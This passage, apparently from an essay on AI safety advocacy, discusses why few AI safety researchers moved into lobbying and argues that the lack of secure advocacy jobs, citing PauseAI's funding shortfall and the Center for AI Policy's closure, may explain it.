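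When large sums arrived, they went mainly to political professionals, not to would-be lobbyists already in AI safety. PauseAI, which had volunteers, remained short of money. This gives less support to the idea that funders were holding back many eager advocates, though it doesn't really show what researchers and volunteers in the field would do with proper funding.

Career security is the least tested explanation, because few advocacy jobs have looked lasting. The Center for AI Policy closed after two years, PauseAI was months from running out of money, and campaign jobs end with the election. Encouragement from career advisers such as 80,000 Hours can't make up for that. Public First says it will continue after the midterms. If it and its allies use some of their money to fund permanent jobs in 2027, AI safety researchers will have a secure alternative to research for almost the first time.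 The number who apply will be better evidence of how much career security matters than anything since 2023.
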